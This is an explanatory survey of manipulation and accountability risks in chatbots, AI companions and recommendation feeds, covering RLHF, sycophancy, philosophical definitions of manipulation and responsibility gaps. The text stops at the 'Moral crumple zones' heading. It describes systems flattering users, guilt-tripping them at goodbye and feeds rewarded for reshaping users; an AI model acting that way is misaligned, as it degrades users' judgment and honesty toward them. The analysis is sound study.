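# Accountability and manipulation risks of AI systems that interact with people at scale

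## Interactive AI, its scale and the kinds of evidence

Socially interactive AI is artificial intelligence that converses with people, keeps them company, or selects and writes what they see from one another, so that its output depends on their reactions. For example, a chatbot rewords its answer when a user objects, and a social media feed fills with cooking videos after a user watches two to the end. Such systems now interact directly with a large share of the world's population. Research and legal texts repeatedly raise the concerns that these systems may manipulate their users and that there may be no one accountable for the results.

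### The systems

General chatbots answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which it uses to write replies. AI companions use the same technology but offer a relationship. The program has a name and a personality, stores what the user told it in earlier conversations, and plays the part of a friend or partner. The boundary between the two is loose, since people can also confide in a general chatbot.

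Recommendation feeds instead select from a pool of posts, videos or accounts far too large for anyone to look through. They predict which items a given user will watch or click and put those at the top. Much of this content comes from other people, and the feed influences users by choosing what they see. The same platforms also have automated accounts, often called social bots, that post and reply under invented human identities. Chatbot users generally know that a machine is writing, but someone who argues with a social bot in a comment thread may never find out, and so has no chance to discount its arguments.

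These products are converging. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-available assistants that work through a user's apps. They learn the user's preferences and remember past conversations and decisions, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. When OpenAI announced a wider release that December, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it promised that dots would "find ways to help before you ask". Such an assistant filters what its user sees, as a feed does, and builds up a history with the user, as a companion does.

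### How many people they reach

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. It had passed one billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number at 1.2 billion, according to Rocha (2026) in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. The number was about the same in early December. Roughly one in twelve weekly users pays, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, though the subscriber count includes business plans.

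The largest published figure for feeds is from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That total also covers the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger, so it is only an upper limit on the daily audience for Meta's feeds. It cannot be added to OpenAI's figure, which is weekly rather than daily and must include a great many of the same people.

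Companions and automated accounts are harder to count. Some people use general chatbots for companionship, but the weekly totals for those chatbots do not separate them from other users. People who run automated accounts that pose as humans have good reason to hide them. The reach of both kinds of system can therefore only be estimated, and the estimates depend heavily on what researchers count.

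### Three problems

Some influence bypasses people's judgment. A chatbot that lists the fees of two banks gives its user information to check. A companion chatbot that responds to "goodbye" with a show of hurt, so that its user stays another half hour, influences the user without offering a reason. This second kind of influence is usually called manipulation, although philosophers and lawyers disagree about where it begins.

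Conversation is a delicate setting for advertising because people disclose so much in it. OpenAI tells prospective advertisers that ChatGPT users explain what they want, what matters to them and what constraints they face. Its advertising system uses the current conversation to pick a relevant advertisement and, in some countries and depending on the user's settings, may also draw on earlier activity. The company says that it labels advertisements clearly, keeps them separate from the answers, and does not let them affect what ChatGPT answers. Even if it keeps these assurances fully, a manipulator would want the same facts that make good advice possible, such as a budget, a fear or a deadline, and the business now earns money at a rate of a billion dollars a year by reaching people when they are close to a decision.

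Harm can also occur without anyone being accountable for it, which roughly means that nobody has to explain what happened and bear the consequences. For example, when a chatbot encourages a user in a dangerous plan, no employee wrote the words. The engineers can say that the behaviour came out of training and that they did not foresee it, and the company can say that the user chose to carry on. All of this may be true, and together it leaves the injured person with nobody to hold accountable.

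Harm is harder to trace when several systems handle the same material. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, describes a person who gets information from one AI and shares it through another, on a platform whose content other AI systems then harvest. The designers of each layer tend to pursue goals for their own layer and ignore its effects on the others. If a false claim spreads this way and someone acts on it, several companies have contributed, but none has seen the whole path.

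An effect too small to matter to any particular user can matter to a whole country when a system has many users. Suppose that 50 million people consult a chatbot before an election, and that it raises support for one candidate among them from 50% to 51%. That is an increase of one percentage point (pp), the unit for the difference between two percentages. It amounts to 500,000 people, enough to decide many elections. Yet someone reading the individual conversations might notice nothing, because on balance only one user in a hundred has changed sides.

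This multiplication is easy to misuse, though. It assumes that an effect measured on some volunteers holds for all 50 million people, that it lasts until polling day, and that no rival system has an equal effect in the opposite direction. It also gives only the net change, so the same 500,000 could result from 1.5 million people moving one way and a million moving the other. With an audience this large, even a small error in the measured effect becomes a large error in the total.

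### How the systems learn from people

When users choose items in a recommendation feed, the platform records their choices and trains its recommendation program on them. The program then selects the next items, which shape the users' next choices, and those become new training data. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) calls this cycle the human-AI feedback loop and describes it as potentially never-ending. The loop makes it hard to tell why a user watches more and more angry political videos. The program may have followed an existing taste or helped to create it, and the viewing record looks the same in both cases. On a large platform, what one user clicks also helps determine what the program shows to others, even if they never meet.

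Chatbots learn from people by another route. A newly built language model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers refine it with human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, raters see two replies to the same request, A and B, and pick the better one. The developer then trains a separate program, the reward model, to give every reply a score *r* that accounts for the raters' choices:

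probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it gives 73%, and if A scores two points more, 88%. Once the reward model predicts human choices reasonably well, it can stand in for the raters and score far more replies than they could read. The developer adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. Developers now combine these scores with other signals, such as grades from other AI models and tasks whose answers a computer can check.

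The formula's weakness is that it contains no term for truth or for the user's long-term good. The score reflects what a rater preferred on reading the reply, so if raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with them, training will push the chatbot towards agreement. The resulting tendency to flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. It can arise without anyone at the company intending it, which is one reason the problems of influence and accountability so often occur together.

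A chatbot therefore adapts quickly within a conversation and more slowly between versions. During a conversation, it responds to what the user has just written, but the underlying model does not change. Between versions, developers adjust the model using the preferences of raters, and sometimes of ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button, which changes the replies everyone receives.

### How to read the studies

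Most disputes about these systems concern whether they cause the changes people observe around them. People who talk to a companion for hours a day may well be lonelier than others, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek one out. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 volunteers to find out whether a chatbot can raise support for a new tax. They randomly assign 1,000 people to discuss the tax with the chatbot and 1,000, the control group, to discuss gardening with it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including things the researchers didn't measure. Anything that happens to everyone during the study, such as a scandal in the news, affects both groups. Any difference in support for the tax between the groups at the end therefore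 reflects the effect of the conversation, plus luck.

A confidence interval indicates how much chance could have affected a result. Say that 50% of the control group and 54% of the other group favour the tax at the end of the study, a difference of 4 pp. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 pp. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval in the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. The interval here includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect, and just as compatible with an effect twice as large as the one observed.

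The same arithmetic applies to the 500,000 voters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 pp, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. A study of 2,000 people will usually miss such a shift, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not show that the effect is absent. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can run trials this large. Outsiders mostly cannot, because, as Pedreschi and colleagues point out, such controlled studies require direct access to a platform's users and its recommendation program.

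Loneliness and many other outcomes have no natural unit. One questionnaire may be scored from 20 to 80 and another from 0 to 10. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the SD of a questionnaire is 10 points, a rise of 1 point is an effect of 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that moves a person from the middle of the population to just above 54% of it, a change that hardly anyone would notice. The change at the extremes is proportionally larger. If clinicians worry about people more than 2 SD above the average, about 2.3% of the population qualifies. If everyone's score rose by 0.1 SD, 2.9% would exceed the same threshold. Among 50 million people, that is about 300,000 additional cases.

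An observational study records what people do without assigning them to groups or otherwise intervening, for instance by analysing Facebook users' behaviour or browser logs. A simulation replaces the people, the platform or both with a computer model, and lets researchers change one setting at a time. Pedreschi and colleagues illustrate the differences with work on recommendation systems. In an experiment on Twitter, Huszár and colleagues compared users who saw the newest posts first with users who saw the personalised timeline. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream parties on the right gained more from it than those on the left. Fleder and colleagues observed customers of a music service and found that those exposed to recommendations bought more and that their purchases were more similar. Using a traffic simulator, Cornacchia and colleagues found that navigation services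 could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once enough drivers used them, an effect that a city would be unlikely to let researchers test on its streets.

Each method pays for its strength somewhere:

- An experiment can establish that a system caused a change in the people who took part, under the conditions of the study.
- An observational study can establish how common a pattern is and who shows it, but needs further evidence before anyone can say what caused it.
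- A simulation can establish what would follow if its assumptions were true.

The categories overlap. A simulation can include a control group, as the traffic study did, which allows a clean comparison between the two groups, but the drivers are still simulated. A large sample does not remove self-selection from an observational study either. If lonely people are more likely to choose companion apps, that bias will remain even in ten million records.

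The feedback loop is hard to study with any of the three methods. A typical dataset records what users chose at a given moment but not what the system had just recommended to them, and platforms do not disclose how often they retrain their programs on the results. Pedreschi and colleagues conclude that researchers need records of the full cycle of recommendations, users' reactions and subsequent retraining. Platforms own nearly all the data needed to assemble such records and seldom make it public.

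## What counts as manipulation by a machine

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which are both easier to recognise. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons to inspect, and coercion leaves the person only one acceptable option, as a mugger does. Broadly, manipulation bypasses or degrades a person's ability to reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgment. Philosophers have not yet agreed on a definition that covers them all.

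Three accounts of manipulation matter most for machines because they place the fault in different things: what the target cannot see, the target's resulting state of mind, or how the influencer chose the method.

### Hidden influence, faulty states and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person does not notice and could not easily discover. They base this definition on how people react afterwards. People who discover they were manipulated feel played because they had misunderstood their own motives, whereas people who gave in to a threat resent it but knew at the time why they gave in. People can usually allow for an influence they know about, but not for a hidden one.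 The definition suits digital services, which collect data on individual weaknesses and work through interfaces that users stop noticing. It is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a warning display for chatbot users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

Open guilt trips are a problem for this account. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how frightened her parents will be, and she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing, yet it still looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases usually try to hide the tactic and fail, so they attempt manipulation without achieving it. Klenk objects that this makes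 manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car dealer's appeal to vanity would be manipulative with a buyer who missed the trick but not with one who spotted it, even though the dealer did the same thing both times. Separating attempts from successes partly answers this objection, since an attempt can be wrong too. But it doesn't explain Janice's case, because her father didn't try to hide what he was doing and still got her to cancel.

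Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks instead at the condition that the influencer tries to produce. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. In Noggle's original version, the standards are the influencer's own, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centered. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so on this version he does not manipulate her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which he manipulates her if her guilt is out of proportion. The objective version is easier to apply to a chatbot because it does not require establishing what the chatbot regards as a fitting emotion.

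Nagging is the hard case for the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times has not obviously planted a false belief or a misplaced feeling. Noggle replied in 2025 that this kind of pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether that is convincing. A tired parent might reasonably judge that an evening's peace is worth a phone, and so would not be acting against their better judgment by giving in.

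On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates when they want another person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without regard to whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. He first called this carelessness, but in a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he prefers "indifference", because a manipulator can be painstaking. In an example he takes from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks arguments will win the election. The voters may end up with true beliefs, but if slogans had worked better, she would have used them.

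This account has the opposite weakness, because it counts too much as manipulation. A job candidate wears a suit because suits make a good impression, but the suit gives the employer hardly any reason to hire the candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against a related view, and it applies equally to Klenk's. Klenk agrees that many ordinary sales would count as manipulation, as would parents coaxing small children. On his view, "manipulation" describes a kind of influence, and whether a particular instance is wrong is a further question. That is consistent, but it removes much of the accusation people want the word to convey. In the 2024 essay, Klenk says that the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative is one of the problems still to be solved.

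### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on one definition. They ask how anyone could measure each dimension in a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate.

An incentive exists when a behaviour would raise the reward that a system receives during training. Carroll and colleagues explain this with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from a system's decisions to the things they affect and on to its reward. Take a feed that chooses a post *a* at time *t* for a user in state *s*, and receives a reward *r* for the user's attention. One of the paths in the diagram is:

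a(t) → s(t+1) → r(t+1)

The post a program shows today changes the user, which affects the reward the program gets tomorrow. Suppose a cooking video scores 5 points today and 5 tomorrow, while an enraging video scores 4 today but makes the user easier to keep engaged, and so scores 8 tomorrow. A program that maximises today's reward picks the cooking video, by 5 points to 4. A program that maximises the total over both days picks the enraging one, by 12 to 10, so it has an incentive to change its user. Optimising only for the next click does not fully protect users, because clickbait gets clicks immediately, and a company that keeps retraining and adjusting a short-sighted program may end up favouring whatever raises profits in the long run.

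A system may also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover the tactic. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, meaning that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If making users feel guilty stopped keeping them in a companion app and the program switched to cliffhangers, the influence would look planned. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it a definition should require. Without any intent requirement, though, a single harmful reply that a system produced while trying out random options would count as manipulation.

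Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Janice's case is a problem for this argument too, because she could still have gone to New York and so does not seem to have been coerced. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking users whether a program influenced them can prompt them to say yes, and hardly anyone understands how a large model works, so in one sense almost everything it does is covert.

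To judge whether a feed has harmed its users, researchers must compare what happened to them with what would otherwise have happened. Comparing users with their earlier selves is not enough, because people change anyway and some changes are good, as when a news app informs its readers. Researchers could instead compare the feed with one in date order, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all, but each baseline may give a different answer. Deciding which changes in political opinion count as damage is even harder, and no measurement will settle it.

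### Manipulation without a manipulator

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation were written about people, who have aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever increase purchases. It could easily settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One response is that manipulation requires intent, so the algorithm does not manipulate. Another is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. A third is that the fault lies with designers who took too little care to prevent this outcome.

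The functional reply is based on why the behaviour exists. Klenk gives the example of subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. The function of the obstacles is to keep customers subscribed, whatever any particular employee intended. Training can give a chatbot's habits a function in the same way. If sycophancy earned high scores in training because raters liked it, its effect on people explains why the chatbot is sycophantic. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* also argues for a concept of manipulation that does not require intention, under which the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

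Scores shaped nearly everything a chatbot writes, including its correct arithmetic, so the functional account needs a second question: would training have favoured the reply even if it had given the user no good reasons? The answer is no for arithmetic that a computer checks, since a wrong sum would have lost points, but yes for praise that raters simply enjoyed. The charge of manipulation therefore applies to a particular habit and the reward behind it, and the same chatbot can manipulate in one reply and reason honestly in the next. The test is hard to apply in practice because developers mix many training signals and outsiders rarely know the mixture.

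Calling the algorithm a manipulator need not excuse the company. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become.

### Process harm and outcome harm

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define manipulative output as output that exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, is likely to change or reinforce a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition does not include what the system or its makers intended.

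They then distinguish process harm, the wrong done by the manner of influence itself, from outcome harm, the bad result that may follow. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation does process harm even when the outcome is good. Susser and colleagues take the same view of a well-meaning manipulator who gets someone to exercise and eat better, because the target is healthier but no longer understands why they act as they do.

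Developers have a practical reason to examine the process an AI system uses to persuade people, because a threat or a fabricated statistic is visible in the reply, while the outcome is hard to judge in advance. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures process harm and outcome harm separately, using the number of manipulative tactics as a proxy for the first and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for the second. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

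Researchers disagree about whether manipulation always involves process harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that it does. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by experiment. If they are right, counting guilt trips in transcripts shows how a chatbot treats people, but not that anyone's capacity to decide has suffered.

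The neighbouring concepts fit around this distinction as follows:

- Deception means causing false beliefs. Susser, Carroll and El-Sayed, with their colleagues, all treat it as a special case of manipulation. True statements can manipulate too: Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a flight by telling them about recent plane crashes.
- Coercion works in the open, by removing acceptable options, and leaves the victim's reasoning intact. El-Sayed and colleagues place it beside persuasion, outside manipulation. Klenk's broader definition allows it to be a form of manipulation.
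- Nudging rearranges choices without removing any, and falls on both sides of the line. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, which helps people think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates when it puts salad at eye level, though the benefit may justify it.

### Three cases

Three example conversations make the accounts easier to compare. In the first, a user tells a chatbot about a plan to put all their savings into a café, without having worked out the rent. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out, and the user signs a lease. In the second, a user says goodbye to a companion app at midnight, the app replies that it will be lonely, and the user stays for another hour. In the third, an undecided voter asks about a proposed rent cap, using a chatbot that a campaign group has set up to oppose it. The chatbot gives thirty accurate facts,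 all against the cap, and the voter comes to oppose it.

| Account | Flattery of a bad plan | Guilt at a goodbye | One-sided true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Hidden, but manipulation only if someone intended it | Doubtful: the appeal is open, though its commercial purpose may not be | Yes, if the campaign conceals its role |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle, objective version) | Yes: a false belief about the plan | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Probably: true beliefs, skewed attention |
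| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes, if training favoured praise because people liked it | Yes, if the reply exists to prolong sessions | Yes, if the chatbot selects facts only for their effect |
| Incentive (Carroll and colleagues) | Approval from raters | Longer sessions, if these earn reward | Changed minds, if these earn reward |
| Intent (Carroll and colleagues) | Unclear: may be a fixed habit | Stronger if the tactic changes when it stops working | Stronger if the chatbot picks facts to suit each voter |
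| Covertness (Carroll and colleagues) | High | Low for the tactic, higher for its purpose | High unless disclosed |
| Harm (Carroll and colleagues) | Worse off than after an honest appraisal | Worse off than after a plain goodbye | Depends on the baseline: a balanced summary, or no chatbot |
| Process harm (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Disputed: relevant facts, but cherry-picked |
| Outcome harm (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Possible loss of savings | Lost sleep, more serious if it happens nightly | Possibly a vote the user would not cast with fuller information |

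Taken strictly, the hidden-influence definition requires intent, so it does not cover the flattery case if nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to flatter. Yet the user would lose the same money in the same way if an engineer had planned the flattery. That seems a good reason to drop the intent requirement for machines, or to replace it with the functional test.

Whether the companion app's reply counts as manipulation depends on what is hidden from the user. The user can see that the reply appeals to guilt, but they may not see that the company gains from a longer session, or they may half believe that somebody is hurt. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have emotions or form bonds, so for them a display of loneliness always carries a risk of deception.

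The accounts differ most over the thirty facts. A defence lawyer's closing speech is just as one-sided, but it misleads nobody about its purpose because the jury knows whom the lawyer represents. Naming the campaign behind a chatbot would largely answer the charge of hidden influence, but not Klenk's charge, since the campaign might still care only about what works. The voter would also still lack the facts on the other side.

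A transcript alone would settle few of these entries. It contains the flattery and the thirty facts, but not what training rewarded, what the campaign group instructed or which replies the company tested. Those records are usually in the company's own files.

### The objection that no influence is neutral

Some defenders of nudges doubt that a line can be drawn between manipulation and other influence. A surgeon has to describe an operation to patients, who are more likely to accept one with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate, though the figures mean the same. Giving both figures does not remove the problem, since one must come first. A chatbot faces this choice in every answer, so these defenders ask why anyone should object to deliberate steering if some steering is unavoidable.

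Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not justify every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another but Jones is still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. For a machine without intentions, the equivalent contrast is between having to present information in some order and using an order that training selected because it influences people. Listing a loan's costs from largest to smallest also affects the borrower, but that rule would be the same whether or not it sold more loans.

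Others accept the premise but conclude the opposite, that all intentional influence by an AI system should count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this definition would include a program that chooses mathematics exercises to help pupils learn faster. Such a program is meant to change what pupils believe, but people can meaningfully consent to that. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come in degrees, depending on how well people understand the influences on them. Many AI replies would then be hard to classify, but the cases of the pupil who asked to learn algebra and the user who was trying to go to bed are clear.

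## What accountability requires and why scale makes it harder

Showing that a chatbot manipulated someone does not settle who must answer for it. The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made landowners give a count of what they owned, and the modern idea still involves someone reporting to a body that can act on the report. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional association or a single journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

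For Bovens, accountability differs from volunteering information because those giving the account may face consequences. These can be informal. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is also a kind of penalty.

This definition excludes several practices that resemble accountability. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but it need not answer questions about the report. Asking users what they want before a launch is consultation, which happens too early to make the company justify what it does later. A thumbs-down button lets users judge a reply, but nobody has to explain the reply.

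A checklist based on the definition has four questions: who must explain, to whom, on what evidence, and with what consequence? Bovens's own list includes questions about which aspect of the conduct is at issue and why the actor feels obliged to explain it, but no separate question about evidence. The checklist adds one because a forum cannot test an explanation of a chatbot's conduct without seeing the conversations. The table applies the checklist to the companion app that responds to "goodbye" by acting hurt.

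| Arrangement | Who explains | To whom | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety report | The company | Nobody in particular | Whatever the company selects | None built in |
| User's complaint | Support staff | One user | That user's own conversations | Perhaps a lost customer |
| Newspaper investigation | The press office, if it chooses | A journalist and readers | Leaks, interviews and the reporter's own tests | Bad publicity |
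| Lawsuit | The company | A court | Records that the court orders it to produce | Damages or an order to change the app |

A lawsuit produces the fullest answers, but it requires someone willing and able to sue. Adding forums does not always help, because each applies its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a company might satisfy a privacy regulator by deleting conversations quickly, and in doing so destroy evidence that a court would later want.

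### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who later co-wrote the hidden-influence account of manipulation, warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability and described four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), also co-written by Nissenbaum, examines how machine learning has affected each barrier.

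The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose contribution caused the harm. When a homework app praises a failing essay, for example, the contributors might include the app's maker, which told the chatbot to be encouraging; the company that trained the underlying model; the raters that company hired, who preferred warm replies; and the school that chose the app. In 1996 the borrowed parts of a program were mostly modules of code. Cooper and colleagues point out that they now include whole trained models, each built by many people for general use, which someone else then applies to a narrow task. They regard tracing the harm as a solvable technical problem and recommend audits at every stage of development. Bovens describes the shortcut of holding the organisation to account as a single actor, without working out which employee did what.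 That works well inside one company, but the homework app involves at least three organisations.

Programmers have long treated bugs as unavoidable, and chatbot makers do the same when they warn under the text box that replies may contain mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly assures someone that two medicines are safe to take together, its maker can say that all language models sometimes invent facts. Cooper and colleagues accept that this excuse is more plausible than it was in 1996, because a statistical system will make some errors however well people build it. But once developers have tools that catch a certain kind of error, that error is no longer inevitable, and leaving it in place starts to look negligent. Computer scientists set out to correct discriminatory outputs when they could have dismissed them as bugs, and they could do the same with sycophancy.

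Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. This mistake is more tempting with chatbots because they can apologise. A user whose AI companion urged them to drop their friends may complain to the companion and get a fluent apology and a promise to do better. This looks like accountability even though the program cannot bear consequences and the complaint may never reach anyone at the company.

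Statistics can serve as a scapegoat too. Suppose a safety filter is designed to catch 94% of messages from users in crisis, and does. It misses 6,000 out of 100,000 such messages, and the company can say of each miss that the filter performed as specified. Cooper and colleagues use the same percentage in their example of a program that detects tumours. People chose that margin of error, so they still owe an explanation of why they considered it good enough.

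Ownership without liability means a company claims strong rights over its product but accepts few duties for what the product does. A chatbot company may own the model and store the conversations while its terms of use tell customers to rely on the replies at their own risk. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits, and that manufacturers blame users for misusing a product, as happened in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. They favour strict liability for a range of these harms, so that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm would pay for it even if nobody proves fault. Victims would no longer bear the cost, but a company could treat compensation as a running expense and never explain why its chatbot behaved as it did.

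### The responsibility gap

All four barriers make it hard to identify a responsible person who may well exist. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for machines that learn, there may be no such person. The argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, even when that manual is just common knowledge. People who burn down their house while using a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because users don't expect candles to explode.

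A learning machine upsets this arrangement by changing its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its program since leaving the factory, and could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. Statistics on how well most lifts perform do not settle who is responsible for this failure. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

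The argument fits recommendation feeds better than chatbots because a constantly retrained feed is much like the lift. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, can test each version before deciding whether to release it, though no one can test every possible conversation. Matthias also concedes that a maker may be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warning. That concession matters for chatbots because it shifts the question from a single unforeseen reply to the decision to release the product.

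In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we firmly intuit there should be. Critics can therefore close the gap by showing either that we expect too much responsibility or that more can be assigned.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller think we demand too much accountability for AI. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if its makers keep failures as rare as the technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming its conclusion, because people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers can calculate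 the loads on a bridge, but there is no agreed limit on how much a chatbot can safely flatter its users.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an overabundance of responsibility for harms involving AI. The argument begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and leave. The parents may ask what happened, and he owes them an answer. Kiener holds that people must answer for any harm they helped to cause if they had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault.

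Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when fog seems to clear, and Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Together the software and tyres make the car skid and crash, though neither would have done so alone. Both people must answer for the crash, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. But there are now too many people to question, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitably placed can volunteer to take responsibility, which lets others hold that person answerable without injustice. But a company that expects to be sued has little reason to volunteer, and some victims will want more than an answer. Kiener allows that blame may follow if the answers reveal a fault, but doubts that it serves any purpose otherwise.

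Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the single term covers four problems with different causes:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to one another, like a doctor who cannot say why a diagnostic program reached its conclusion.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because a private supplier will not disclose how its software works.
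- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

They add that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn.

Matthias's dilemma is much weaker if blame is separated from explanation. Bovens's definition does not require a culprit, so a forum can make a company explain a reply that no employee could have foreseen. Cooper and colleagues note that people may have to account for a harm they did not directly cause, because they have the money to pay for it, the knowledge to explain it or a senior position. People can still be held accountable when no one is to blame, if an institution is strong enough to impose that duty. Matthias now also stresses power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like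 Google and Apple.

### Moral crumple zones

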